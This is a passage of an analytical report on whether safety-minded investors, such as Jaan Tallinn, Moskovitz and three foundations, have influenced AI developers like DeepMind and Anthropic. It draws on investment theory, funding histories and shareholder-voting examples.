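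Oehmke and Opp prove a general version of this in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2025). They assume that profit-seeking investors will fund anything that breaks even, so the responsible fund is never the only source of money. They also assume that the founder has limited wealth, and that investors can see which technology she uses but not how hard she works. She must therefore keep enough of the profit to stay motivated, which limits how much outside money she can raise. Under these assumptions, a responsible fund changes her choice of technology only if it earns less than it would on an ordinary investment.

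To have an effect, the fund must also care about the harm a company would do without its money, which can make a dirty company the better investment. A fund that cares only about harm done by companies in its own portfolio will buy companies that would have been clean anyway, earn a normal return and change nothing.

Their model also shows how outside money can lead a well-meaning founder to choose a more harmful plan. Suppose a cautious plan earns 5 per unit of size, while an aggressive plan earns 6 but does harm that the founder counts as a loss of 2. At equal size she prefers the cautious plan, by 5 to 4. Now suppose investors will finance 100 units of the cautious plan but 150 of the aggressive one, because it is more profitable. The cautious plan is then worth 500 to her and the aggressive plan 600, so she chooses the aggressive plan. Oehmke and Opp find that the responsible fund does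 best to offer such a founder financing for a larger cautious plan than profit-seeking investors would support. This seems relevant to AI developers, whose success depends heavily on how much computing power they can afford.

Anthropic's early backers may have had influence even though they made enormous profits rather than a real loss. Oehmke and Opp predict that responsible funds with above-normal returns have no effect, but their model assumes that ordinary investors judge every company's prospects correctly. More than 20 firms turned Anthropic down, and some of them misjudged it badly. An investor who supplies money that nobody else will can make a difference and also get rich. However, her large profits leave her willingness to make a sacrifice untested.

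A restriction also has to stay in place after the money has arrived. In the example, dropping it later would add 30 to the value of the shares. In the version where the founders accept the loss, ordinary investors would gain 20 of this and the mission-aligned investor 10, the amount she gave up, so she would have her money back but would have achieved nothing. Oehmke and Opp describe two ways to prevent this. The company can write the technology into a contract with the fund, or it can sell the fund voting shares and everyone else non-voting ones. They prefer voting shares where nobody can write a good enough contract. "Do not release an unsafe model" would be very hard to define in advance, so votes are probably the better protection for an AI developer.

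Each small investor also has a reason to leave the financial sacrifice to others, because a safer company benefits everyone, including people who contributed nothing. Oehmke and Opp show that a fund of this kind can still raise money if one person cares enough, if a group coordinates, or if people enjoy having done their part. This helps explain why hopes for AI developers depend on a few rich individuals and foundations.

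The example assumes that someone will build the unrestricted version if nobody pays for the restriction. Some founders would abandon the project instead. In that case, the investor's 10 creates a developer that would not otherwise exist, and even a careful developer may do some harm or push its competitors to move faster. Her money then improves safety only if the careful company's good influence outweighs these effects.

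### When the money changes nothing

If the restricted project in the example were worth 105 instead of 90, and the founders wanted the restriction enough to accept shares worth 5 instead of 20, ordinary investors would supply the full 100. A mission-aligned investor who provided 40 of that would receive shares worth 40, and the company would behave the same way it would have without her.

The ordinary investors she displaced still have 40 to invest, and they may put it into a rival with no restriction. If the rival was short of money, it can now buy more computing power, and the mission-aligned investment has made matters slightly worse. If the rival could already raise as much as it wanted, the extra 40 makes no difference there either. Many investors own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so money that one company doesn't take could easily end up at the other.

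The investor may not be able to tell whether her money would change the founders' decision. With the restricted project worth 105, the founders lose 15 by keeping the restriction. A subsidy of 1 changes their decision if they value the restriction at 14, but if they value it at 16, they would have kept it anyway. So the cases where a small subsidy is enough look almost identical to those where none is needed, and founders have a reason to appear less committed than they are. Oehmke and Opp avoid this problem by assuming that investors can observe how much a founder cares, perhaps from past decisions.

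Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, model investors who compete to own socially valuable companies. They find that the most common approaches to social investing do less good and earn less than the alternatives. Oehmke and Opp, discussing an earlier version, conclude that investors who simply favor good companies may just displace profit-seeking investors. They can even bid against the funds that would have made a difference. Green and Roth also conclude that a company can sometimes do more good by raising its profits than by directly raising its social value. One likely reason is that when ordinary investors are happy to fund a good company, scarce social capital is left for companies that need it. A profitable, safety-minded AI developer would then be a poor place for mission-aligned money.

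Evidence from outside AI suggests that displacement is common. In *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?*, Cole, Jeng and colleagues (2023) found that investors with social goals were more patient than traditional ones and more willing to take risks and enter new industries. This supports the early steps of the argument. But the study found only limited support for the claim that these investors fund companies that could not have raised traditional money. According to Rittenberg, 60% of the funding rounds with an impact investor also included a traditional one. Only about 7% of impact investors never invested alongside traditional ones, and a further analysis of who invests with whom put the share that seemed to add something at 12%. The 7% and 12% figures may be too low, because a traditional investor who joined a round would not necessarily have supplied the rest of the money.

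Other research suggests that impact investors are at least sincere. Lerner, Lithell and Phillips found that the companies they back give larger shares of pay rises to minorities and rank-and-file workers, though impact investors may choose companies that are already inclined to do this. A public mandate doesn't guarantee results either. Andonov, Li and Smeets (2026) found that venture investments by development finance institutions, which invest for public purposes, generally fall short of those purposes. Investing directly in companies seemed to work better.

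### The conditions for a real effect

The argument works only if a developer would struggle to raise enough capital with the restriction in place. Needing tens of billions of dollars isn't enough to meet this condition if ordinary investors would still supply the money. A developer with many willing investors can meet it if they would leave once the company gave up a large part of its income.

The investor has to make a financial sacrifice, or at least risk one that others won't. She could pay more than the market price, or put in money after a refusal has frightened other investors away. Buying sought-after shares on the same terms as everyone else doesn't qualify, whatever her motives.

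The investor also needs binding terms or votes, unless the founders can be relied on to keep the restriction themselves. A friendly shareholder without them can support a refusal but cannot stop the company from reversing it.

Finally, the founders must already want to refuse, or persuading them becomes very expensive. In the first example, their commitment cut the investor's sacrifice from 30 to 10. At a frontier developer, paying indifferent founders to give up a major source of income could cost billions of dollars. But founders who are committed enough and can raise money from anyone will refuse without the investor's help. Mission-aligned money therefore matters most for founders who want to refuse but cannot quite afford to.

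## Did the early safety-minded backers change DeepMind and Anthropic?

DeepMind and Anthropic both had founders who worried about AI before the companies had any investors. Both also took early money from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large round. Tallinn invests his own fortune and believes AI could cause human extinction, so he is about as clear an example of a mission-aligned investor as any. If such investors change what a developer does, his record at these two companies is a good place to look for evidence.

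Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, based on a 2023 interview, traces Jaan Tallinn's concern about AI to a four-hour conversation in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was already warning about the technology. Tallinn later put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. He said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care."

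### DeepMind before the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis's biographer says in Mounk's interview, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on AI safety. Tallinn backed the company early and joined its board.

*DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of DeepMind, reports that Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised early on. Unlike the safety-minded backers, Thiel had said in 2009 that his biggest fear about the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, was that it would take too long to arrive. Tallinn's seat gave him a vote and early knowledge of DeepMind's plans, but in his 2023 and 2026 interviews he did not credit it with changing any particular decision.

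Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. The early investors earned a return of 5,000%, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million. The sale also ended their influence as shareholders, because Google now owned the company and could choose its directors. A small shareholder can seldom stop a sale that the founders and larger holders want. Google could also supply far more computing power than a few wealthy backers could.

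### What Google promised, and what it did

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that Google would not use its technology for military purposes. When a magazine interviewer told Hassabis that he had signed a contract to that effect, he did not dispute it. Mallaby says that Hassabis also wanted an independent board with the final say over how Google released AI. Both accounts present these demands as Hassabis's, not his investors'.

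The independent board met once, in 2015. Elon Musk, another early DeepMind investor, chaired the meeting even though he had helped set up OpenAI as a competitor. Mallaby calls the meeting a disaster. Suleyman warned that people who lost their jobs to AI would come after its makers with pitchforks, and Eric Schmidt of Google replied that new jobs would replace the old ones.

DeepMind then spent three years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, in secret talks known as Project Mario. According to Mallaby, who obtained leaked documents, the talks failed because Google would not give outsiders a say over its proprietary technology. The founders could threaten to resign, but they had already sold the company. Shareholders with votes might have helped them, but Tallinn and the other early backers no longer had votes.

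Google's employees had more success. After they protested in 2018, Google dropped a military contract, published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and abandoned its bid for another contract worth $10 billion. The same year, DeepMind and its three founders signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded. He may therefore have kept some influence over DeepMind after the sale, but he could have run that campaign without having invested in the company.

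In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He later argued that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments. He said Google would still require a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

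In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for any lawful government purpose. The reported contract includes a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. More than 600 employees had signed a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, resigned.

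But Google hasn't accepted every military job. In February 2026, twelve years after DeepMind's early backers left, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but an internal ethics review reportedly led to the decision.

After a sale, investors keep only the influence that the contract preserves and that somebody will enforce. DeepMind's former shareholders had been paid and had little reason to sue. The founders who stayed worked for Google, and Hassabis publicly defended the change. Because the contract is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2014 condition expired, the parties renegotiated it, or Google broke it. In April 2026 Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he was "pretty sure" much of Hassabis's effort goes into navigating Google's internal politics.

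### Anthropic's founders choose their backers

Anthropic's founders had already seen how a large investor can affect a research organization. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, reported that the founders left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and tensions had grown between research and commercial interests.

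Their concern about safety predated that investment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an article in The Information, reports that before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Dario Amodei's safety team feared the model might reach human-level general intelligence. That concern held up Microsoft's money for months. Amodei was apparently willing to delay a billion dollars over safety before he had any investors of his own.

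Tallinn knew Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had offered to fund safety research at OpenAI, but never put money into it. Accounts differ on who approached whom about Anthropic. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company. According to Forbes Kazakhstan's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei approached Tallinn while looking for investors in early 2021. If Amodei picked a backer he knew to be patient, Tallinn's involvement was partly a result of the founders' caution, not its cause.

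Tallinn led the $124 million round that Anthropic announced in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, and in 2026 he said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had done so "to promote safety, not racing" (New York Times, quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Moskovitz became a board observer and has since transferred the shares to a nonprofit. The round also included Eric Schmidt, who had played down Suleyman's warning about jobs at the DeepMind meeting. That doesn't show that Schmidt was indifferent to safety, but we can't assume that everyone in the round shared Tallinn's views. Tallinn and the other named investors, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, invested again in 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. Anthropic's announcement of that round does not name Moskovitz or Schmidt.

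Anthropic did not publish a valuation for the 2021 round, and later estimates conflict. A post-money valuation of $500 million would have given the new investors about 25% of the company, while $1 billion would have given them about 12%. Either way, they would have held a substantial minority but could not have outvoted the founders.

The early safety-minded backers may have influenced Anthropic more through their patience than through their votes. In 2021 Anthropic planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, and Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term." A venture fund might have accepted that plan too, but it would probably have wanted a higher valuation within a year or two. If the backers' patience helped, it was most likely between this round and the release of Claude in 2023, when Anthropic had no product to sell and a demanding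 investor could have pushed it to launch one.

### Why Tallinn turned down a board seat

As the lead investor, Tallinn could have joined Anthropic's board. He said on *Manifold* that he chose not to because he saw a conflict of interest and a seat would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. A director has to be loyal to the company, while the institute campaigns for limits on companies like Anthropic.

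The conflict became real within two years, when the institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic did not sign, citing a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that he was disappointed in Anthropic and the other developers he had funded. It would have been hard for a director to promote the letter and then criticize his own company for ignoring it.

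Tallinn still wanted someone on the board who shared his worries. According to Semafor, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz. Muehlhauser served on the board for about three years, until 2024, giving Anthropic a director with ties to two of its early backers. But he had only one vote and the same duty of loyalty that had deterred Tallinn. People outside the company don't know whether he changed any decisions.

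By 2023 Tallinn thought his approach had failed because, he told Semafor, people at the developers were worried in private but tried to avoid any public steps to address the problem. He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than the other developers he had seen. But he doubted that it or anyone else should be building frontier AI systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

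Tallinn's view of Anthropic had improved somewhat by April 2026. He described its decision to delay the release of its Mythos model as the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies would not regulate themselves. Hsu asked whether Tallinn had helped to bring about the delay. "Not directly," he said, adding that each stakeholder had less say as the board grew, and that people who live elsewhere, as he does, find it hard to keep up with the company. Later in the recording, he said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

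This is candid testimony from someone who could easily have claimed some credit. It suggests that Anthropic's most recent act of restraint did not depend on its first lead investor, although he may have had an indirect effect that he cannot see.

Other investors seem to have had no more success in influencing Amodei. According to 凤凰网, a director proposed a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, such as new drugs, at a closed meeting for investors and advisers in 2026. Amodei rejected the idea on the spot because he thought the issue was closer to human survival than to ordinary public relations. The outlet also reports complaints that he ignores even experienced technology executives. A chief executive who overrules commercially minded investors so readily has less need of safety-minded ones to protect him, and he can ignore their advice too.

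### Would ordinary investors have paid?

Tallinn doubts that Anthropic needed his money. In a later online exchange with a critic of his investments, he wrote that without him and Moskovitz, the founders could have set up the company and raised a similar amount just as easily, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought venture capital would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as it did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He had the impression that Amodei and his co-founders did not want venture investors' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

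The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more than 20 firms turned down Anthropic's early pitch, which is evidence against the view that the company would have raised the money without its safety-minded backers. But a start-up needs only one willing lead investor, and firms often reject a company at one price that they would accept at another. Tallinn had inside knowledge of the round, but he also has a reason to believe that the money would have come anyway, since it would mean that he did not speed up AI development. The evidence is too thin to settle the matter, but without those backers, a later or smaller round on harder terms seems more likely than no company at all.

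In Oehmke and Opp's model, a responsible investor changes a company by accepting a lower return. Tallinn's remark about the valuation implies that if Anthropic could have sold its shares to ordinary investors for more, the founders made the sacrifice instead. Suppose a venture fund would have valued the company at $1 billion after the round, and Tallinn's group valued it at $700 million. To raise $124 million from the investors they preferred, the founders would have given up 17.7% of the company instead of 12.4%, and those investors would have bought their shares at a discount.

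Nobody has published the competing offers, if there were any, so these figures are only illustrative. But founders willing to pay such a price already wanted to limit return pressure. Tallinn would have helped by being a patient investor they could sell to. This probably had less effect than the founders' own preference, and it lasted only until Anthropic needed more money than such investors could provide. By early 2023 Google had invested $300 million.

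### Did the money speed up the race?

Critics object that Tallinn helped create another competitor in a race he considers dangerous. He had the same worry at the time. He told Semafor that a company focused on safety was welcome, but "this is proliferation."

Tallinn's account of DeepMind's strategy strengthens the objection. He said on Hsu's podcast that Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use the time to make the technology safer. The plan stopped working when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because staff and ideas moved between the companies and no one could stay far ahead. On this account, Anthropic, Tallinn's second major AI investment, helped to undermine the safety plan of DeepMind, his first. But OpenAI had already damaged that plan before Anthropic existed, and Google might never have let DeepMind stop.

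Tallinn replies that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, so Anthropic would have joined the race without him. The defense is reasonable, but if it is correct, he also deserves little credit for Anthropic's existence or any good it has done.

| | If ordinary investors would have paid | If they would not have paid |
|---|---|---|
| AI race | Little change | An extra competitor, or one that started earlier |
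| Anthropic | The same founders, with more patient owners | A company that would otherwise not exist, or would have started later |
| Profits on the shares | Available for Tallinn's grants instead of going to a venture fund's backers | Available for Tallinn's grants |

The reply is also weaker for a group of investors than for one person. Tallinn acknowledged in the exchange that his policy tends to match those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute. An argument that persuaded Tallinn to stay out might also have persuaded Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Anthropic would then have had to replace several investors at once. Investors who ask whether somebody else would have paid usually miss this possibility because they assume that everyone else's decision stays the same. Tallinn's critic would have preferred safety-minded funders to coordinate in this way and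 refuse to help another such company start, but conceded that the funders would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost influence and profits.

Those profits are central to Tallinn's case. He described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. His giving grows with his wealth, and his AI shares work as a kind of insurance because they should be worth most if AI progresses quickly, which is when he considers his giving most useful. He estimated in 2026 that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on building AI and at most $1 billion on safety research, so even a modest share of Anthropic's gains could make a difference to safety research.

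This part of the argument does not depend on having influence over Anthropic. It would apply equally to shares in a careless developer, provided that buying them did not help the developer much. It does depend on the grants doing good, which Tallinn does not assume. He said on Hsu's podcast that some technical safety research had helped to make AI more capable, and that it is much easier to have an impact than to tell whether it is positive or negative.

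### Approval and criticism

When well-known safety funders invest in a company, they also signal approval of it. According to Tallinn, another potential investor in Anthropic stayed out largely for this reason. Tallinn hesitated for the same reason and discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He invested anyway, and later wrote that a world in which he had declined did not seem obviously better to him, although the difference might still become apparent.

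The signal sent by having safety-minded backers could have been worth more to Anthropic than their cash. Tallinn thought it plausible that naming "aligned" investors had helped the company recruit its first staff, though he was unsure. On Hsu's podcast, he said that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, so a leader who acknowledges it has more authority with them, and one who dismisses it struggles to hire. He saw some evidence of this in the billions that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had paid to attract talent. If he is right, a reputation for safety saves a developer money, and backers known for their concern about AI add to that reputation whether or not they influence what the developer does.

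The critic suggested that Tallinn publish his worries about a company before investing, so that engineers could consider them when deciding whether to work there. Tallinn answered that, outside AI, he could not remember ever worrying that a start-up might do more harm than good. That explains why investors don't usually issue such warnings, but not why he shouldn't issue them for AI companies, where he does have that worry.

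The critic also argued that investing in a company makes it socially harder to speak out against it later. Anthropic's early backers have still spoken out. Tallinn complained about the company in public in 2023. In December 2026, *Suosnivač Skypea i ulagač u AI* (Koprek, 2026) reported his warning that humanity could die out within the next few years. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported that he also told the BBC that AI training "needs to stop." When Anthropic listed, Moskovitz said that it and every other frontier developer should slow down. Investors may still hold back milder or more specific complaints without outsiders knowing. Tallinn said that he has good relationships with all the people who run the leading AI companies and finds it easy to be friendly with them because his worry about AI is intellectual and barely affects his day-to-day feelings.

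Neither man's public appeals have made Anthropic slow down. This is an imperfect test of Tallinn's influence, because he does not want the company to stop alone. He argued on *Manifold* that a developer that slowed down by itself would only drop out of the race while the others carried on. He wants rules that would bind all of them. For a while he talked to legislators about such rules, but he made little progress with the current US administration, so he is now putting more effort into building public demand.

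## What can a foundation with a very small stake achieve?

Most foundations can buy only a few shares in an AI developer, often from another investor, and hope that the company listens. Even Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, doubts that he can change the company's decisions, and most foundations could never afford a stake like his. In 2024 three foundations bought a few Anthropic shares that had belonged to a much larger backer who had also seemed committed to AI safety.

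### How FTX's stake ended up in Abu Dhabi

Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the crypto exchange FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million round in 2022. He looked like a mission-aligned investor because he belonged to the effective altruism movement and, as Fortune (2025) notes, backed several efforts to reduce the danger from AI. FTX supplied a reported $500 million, or 86% of the round. Anthropic also named two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the investors, so nearly all the money depended on Bankman-Fried's businesses.

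Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) puts FTX's original stake at 13.56%. Amodei told the outlet that Bankman-Fried was optimistic about AI's progress, interested in safety and seemed a good fit. But Amodei had also seen enough red flags to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. Forkast reported that US prosecutors alleged FTX's $500 million stake in Anthropic was bought with customers' money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. If the prosecutors were right about the stake, Bankman-Fried, who had seemed to have no outside backers, was investing money that customers could withdraw at any time.

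The managers of the bankruptcy estate had to repay those customers and had no duty to consider AI safety. In March 2024 they agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of the holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi, took more than half for $500 million. CNBC's *FTX estate sells majority stake in startup Anthropic for $884 million* (2024) linked ATIC to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the United Arab Emirates. The trading firm Jane Street paid $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. Anthropic's founders had some influence over who bought the shares. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* reported that they told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia.

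The estate sold its last 15 million shares a few months later, again for about $30 each. The venture firm G Squared bought 4.5 million of them, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024) reports that more than 20 other venture funds also took part. The two sales raised about $1.3 billion for creditors who were waiting for their money. At Anthropic's listing price in November 2026, the same shares would have been worth about $37 billion.

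The largest stake that a safety-minded backer had bought in Anthropic therefore stayed under that backer's control for less than a year. A stake stays mission-aligned only as long as its owner can afford to keep it, unless a contract restricts who may buy it next. Amodei had been cautious about the original investor and sold FTX only non-voting shares, so the new owners gained no control over Anthropic when they bought them.

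### What three foundations bought, and what they asked for

Mike Kubzansky, then the head of Omidyar Network, had first tried to join an Anthropic funding round led by Menlo Ventures, in which his money would have gone to the company, but he was too late. When FTX's shares came up for sale, he called Darren Walker, the president of the Ford Foundation, and then nearly a dozen other foundation heads. Some were interested but couldn't get approval before the auction deadline. A couple of foundations withdrew because they doubted the purchase would do any good. ImpactAlpha quotes Kubzansky's account of their objection: "They've got so much money. What do they need our money for?"

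Ford, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought less than 1% of the shares in the March sale, even though none of the money would reach Anthropic and they were paying the same price as everyone else. Their purchase was about one in 180 of all the Anthropic shares FTX had owned. "We're under no illusions," Kubzansky said about how much influence this would bring. The shares on sale had no voting rights, according to Cryptonewz (2024).

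The foundations hoped to consult regularly with Anthropic and to raise concerns as investors rather than as outside campaigners. They mainly asked that workers have a say when companies introduce AI. Kubzansky had in mind a guide to good practice that Anthropic could give its customers. He also wanted to support people who were already trying to help the company keep its commitments. A customer guide would cost Anthropic very little, so getting one would be weak evidence that the foundations could persuade the company to turn down a large contract.

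Omidyar Network (2024) hoped that mission-aligned investors, even with a small portion of the shares, would help protect Anthropic's priorities. In the same statement, it praised the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a buffer against direct investor influence, but the trust also protects Anthropic from the foundations' influence.

Two years later, ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reported that the stake had given the three investors "greater visibility into the industry." Learning more about AI companies could be valuable to a foundation that also funds work on technology policy, but the article doesn't credit the foundations with changing anything Anthropic did. ImpactAlpha had good reason to report such a success, because Ford is one of its investors and both Ford and Omidyar Network have sponsored its projects, as it disclosed in 2024.

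Some supporters of the purchase expected more. In ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negrón acknowledged that the stake brought no particular governance or voting rights, but wondered whether the foundations could have more influence than the stake's size implied. They urged foundations to invest earlier, while a company's culture and incentives are easier to change. Susan Mac Cormac, a corporate lawyer they interviewed, wanted investors to obtain a voice on the board and legal protection for the company's mission that would survive later funding rounds. Tallinn's experience supports her position more than it supports investing early on its own, since he invested as early as anyone but could rely only on persuasion.

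### Did the stake really rise thirtyfold?

Reports differ on how much the foundations invested. The three purchases that ImpactAlpha listed in 2024 add up to $7.5 million, but two of its 2026 articles, the one on visibility and *After Anthropic showdown, investors seek guardrails for responsible AI*, give the total as $5 million. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because the foundations bought just under 250,000 shares at about $30 each. The later articles may have reported Ford's $5 million as the total.

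The article on visibility also said that the stake's value had risen about thirtyfold. That looks too high for spring 2026, when the article appeared. Anthropic's May round priced its shares at $589.01, about 20 times what the foundations had paid, according to Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares. Private resale prices may have been higher. Anthropic split each share into ten in September, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), so the foundations' purchase price became equivalent to $3 a share. The listing price of $83 was about 28 times that. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), bringing the gain very close to thirtyfold.

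| | Paid in 2024 | Approximate shares after the split | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $5 million | 1.67 million | $138 million |
| Omidyar Network | $1.5 million | 0.5 million | $42 million |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | $1 million | 0.33 million | $28 million |
| Total | $7.5 million | 2.5 million | $208 million |

These values assume that the foundations kept all their shares. The profit matters little to Ford, which had $16 billion in 2024, but quite a lot to Nathan Cummings, whose endowment was about $450 million in 2018. Both can use it for grants. Like Tallinn's profits, this benefit doesn't depend on influence over Anthropic.

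### Would votes help?

Small shareholders have more formal ways to press a listed company than a private one. In the United States, those with voting shares have long been able to put proposals to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. Most proposals are requests, which the board may ignore even if a majority supports them. Anthropic's foundation shareholders did not have this option while the company was private, but they may have it now. Anthropic says its current non-voting shares are held primarily by strategic business partners, which suggests that financial investors like the foundations hold voting shares.

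Amazon's shareholders voted in 2019 on two proposals about Rekognition, the company's facial recognition software. One was a request that Amazon stop selling it to governments unless the board concluded that it would not contribute to human rights violations. It received 2.4% of the vote. The other was a request only for an independent study of the risks, and it received 27.5%. Evidently, many investors were willing to ask Amazon for information but not to ask it to give up customers. Amazon suspended police use of the software in June 2020 after nationwide protests over policing, not because of a shareholder vote.

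Large shareholders also lose votes on shareholder proposals. In December 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Microsoft's biggest investors, supported a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with significant human rights concerns. The proposal failed, even though Microsoft has no founder whose shares carry extra votes.

Outside shareholders at Alphabet, Google's parent company, cannot outvote the founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares that carry ten votes each, which together give them just over half of all votes. Suppose they have 51% and vote against a proposal on military AI. The proposal would fail with 49% even if every outside shareholder voted for it. A result of 12% would mean that about 24% of the outside votes (12/49) were in favor. The published result at a company like this therefore understates outside shareholders' support by about half.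 A board could use this calculation to gauge outside investors' views, but would have no obligation to act on them.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders are in the same position. Its co-founders also control the general vote, so outside shareholders could all agree on a candidate and still fail to elect them. That vote elects only three of the seven directors, as Zinner explains.

### How Engine No. 1 won at ExxonMobil

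The best-known victory by a very small shareholder came at the oil company ExxonMobil. Engine No. 1, a new investment firm, owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares, a stake worth roughly $40 million. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of its four candidates to the company's twelve-member board, over management's objections. The three foundations own a similar fraction of Anthropic, so the size of their stake alone doesn't explain why they have so much less power.

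Exxon had no controlling founder, and each share carried one vote. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held about a fifth of the shares for their clients, and each voted for at least two of Engine No. 1's candidates. Large public pension funds had supported the campaign from early on. Engine No. 1 therefore needed only enough shares to enter the contest and enough money to run the campaign, which cost more than $10 million. The vote was also for board seats, so its result was binding, which a vote on a shareholder proposal usually isn't.

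Exxon was vulnerable because its investors were unhappy with years of poor returns, followed by a loss of more than $22 billion in 2020. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was spending too much on projects that might never be profitable, and that it had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. It proposed directors with experience in the energy industry, which Exxon's outside directors largely lacked. Shareholders could support the campaign because they cared about the climate, wanted better returns, or both.

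A campaign to make an AI developer refuse a profitable contract would be much harder, because it would ask shareholders to accept less money. Anthropic's rising share price would also make it hard to argue that management had failed. The campaign could still appeal to the same kind of investors if the contract threatened the company's reputation or its relations with other customers.

Even three board seats may not change a company much. In 2022 Exxon announced a target of net-zero emissions from its own operations, but in 2023 it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion.

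### Could pension funds set conditions?

Venture funds hold much larger stakes in AI developers than these foundations do. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* argues that the funds' limited partners could use their position. It identified at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, that had invested in 32 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose generative AI had actual or possible military uses. Many teachers and nurses may therefore own part of a frontier developer through their pensions without knowing it.

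The Centre wants pension funds to commit money to a venture fund only if its manager accepts certain conditions. These could require the manager to report on military uses of the companies' products, assess human rights risks before investing, and follow rules separating civilian from military data. Pension funds could also agree in advance on what would make them withdraw from an investment. Some worry that giving the manager instructions would end the pension funds' status as limited partners. The Centre replies that pension funds already negotiate fees and lists of forbidden investments, and that asking for protection against risk does not amount to control.

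A pension fund with $50 million in a $500 million venture fund that owns 1% of a developer has an indirect stake of 0.1% and no say over the developer. It has more influence over the fund's manager, because it can refuse to invest in the next fund. With a yearly fee of 2%, withholding $50 million would cost the manager $1 million a year. If backers who supplied half the money threatened to do the same, $5 million a year would be at risk. The most successful managers could probably replace these backers, since few firms have repeatedly tripled investors' money. A manager with an average record would have to take the threat more seriously.

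But the manager owns only 1% of the developer and cannot make it refuse a contract either. If the manager has promised not to hold companies that do military work, the manager has to sell, and the shares go to an investor who made no such promise. These conditions would change a developer's ownership more than its behavior, unless so many funds adopted them that companies struggled to raise money.

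Strict rules against military AI could remove investors who might have supported a company's refusal to allow some military uses. The Centre calls Anthropic's decision to uphold basic limits on military use commendable, but still lists it among 32 companies because the US military has used Claude. A pension fund with such a rule might have to avoid the company that the three foundations chose for its values.

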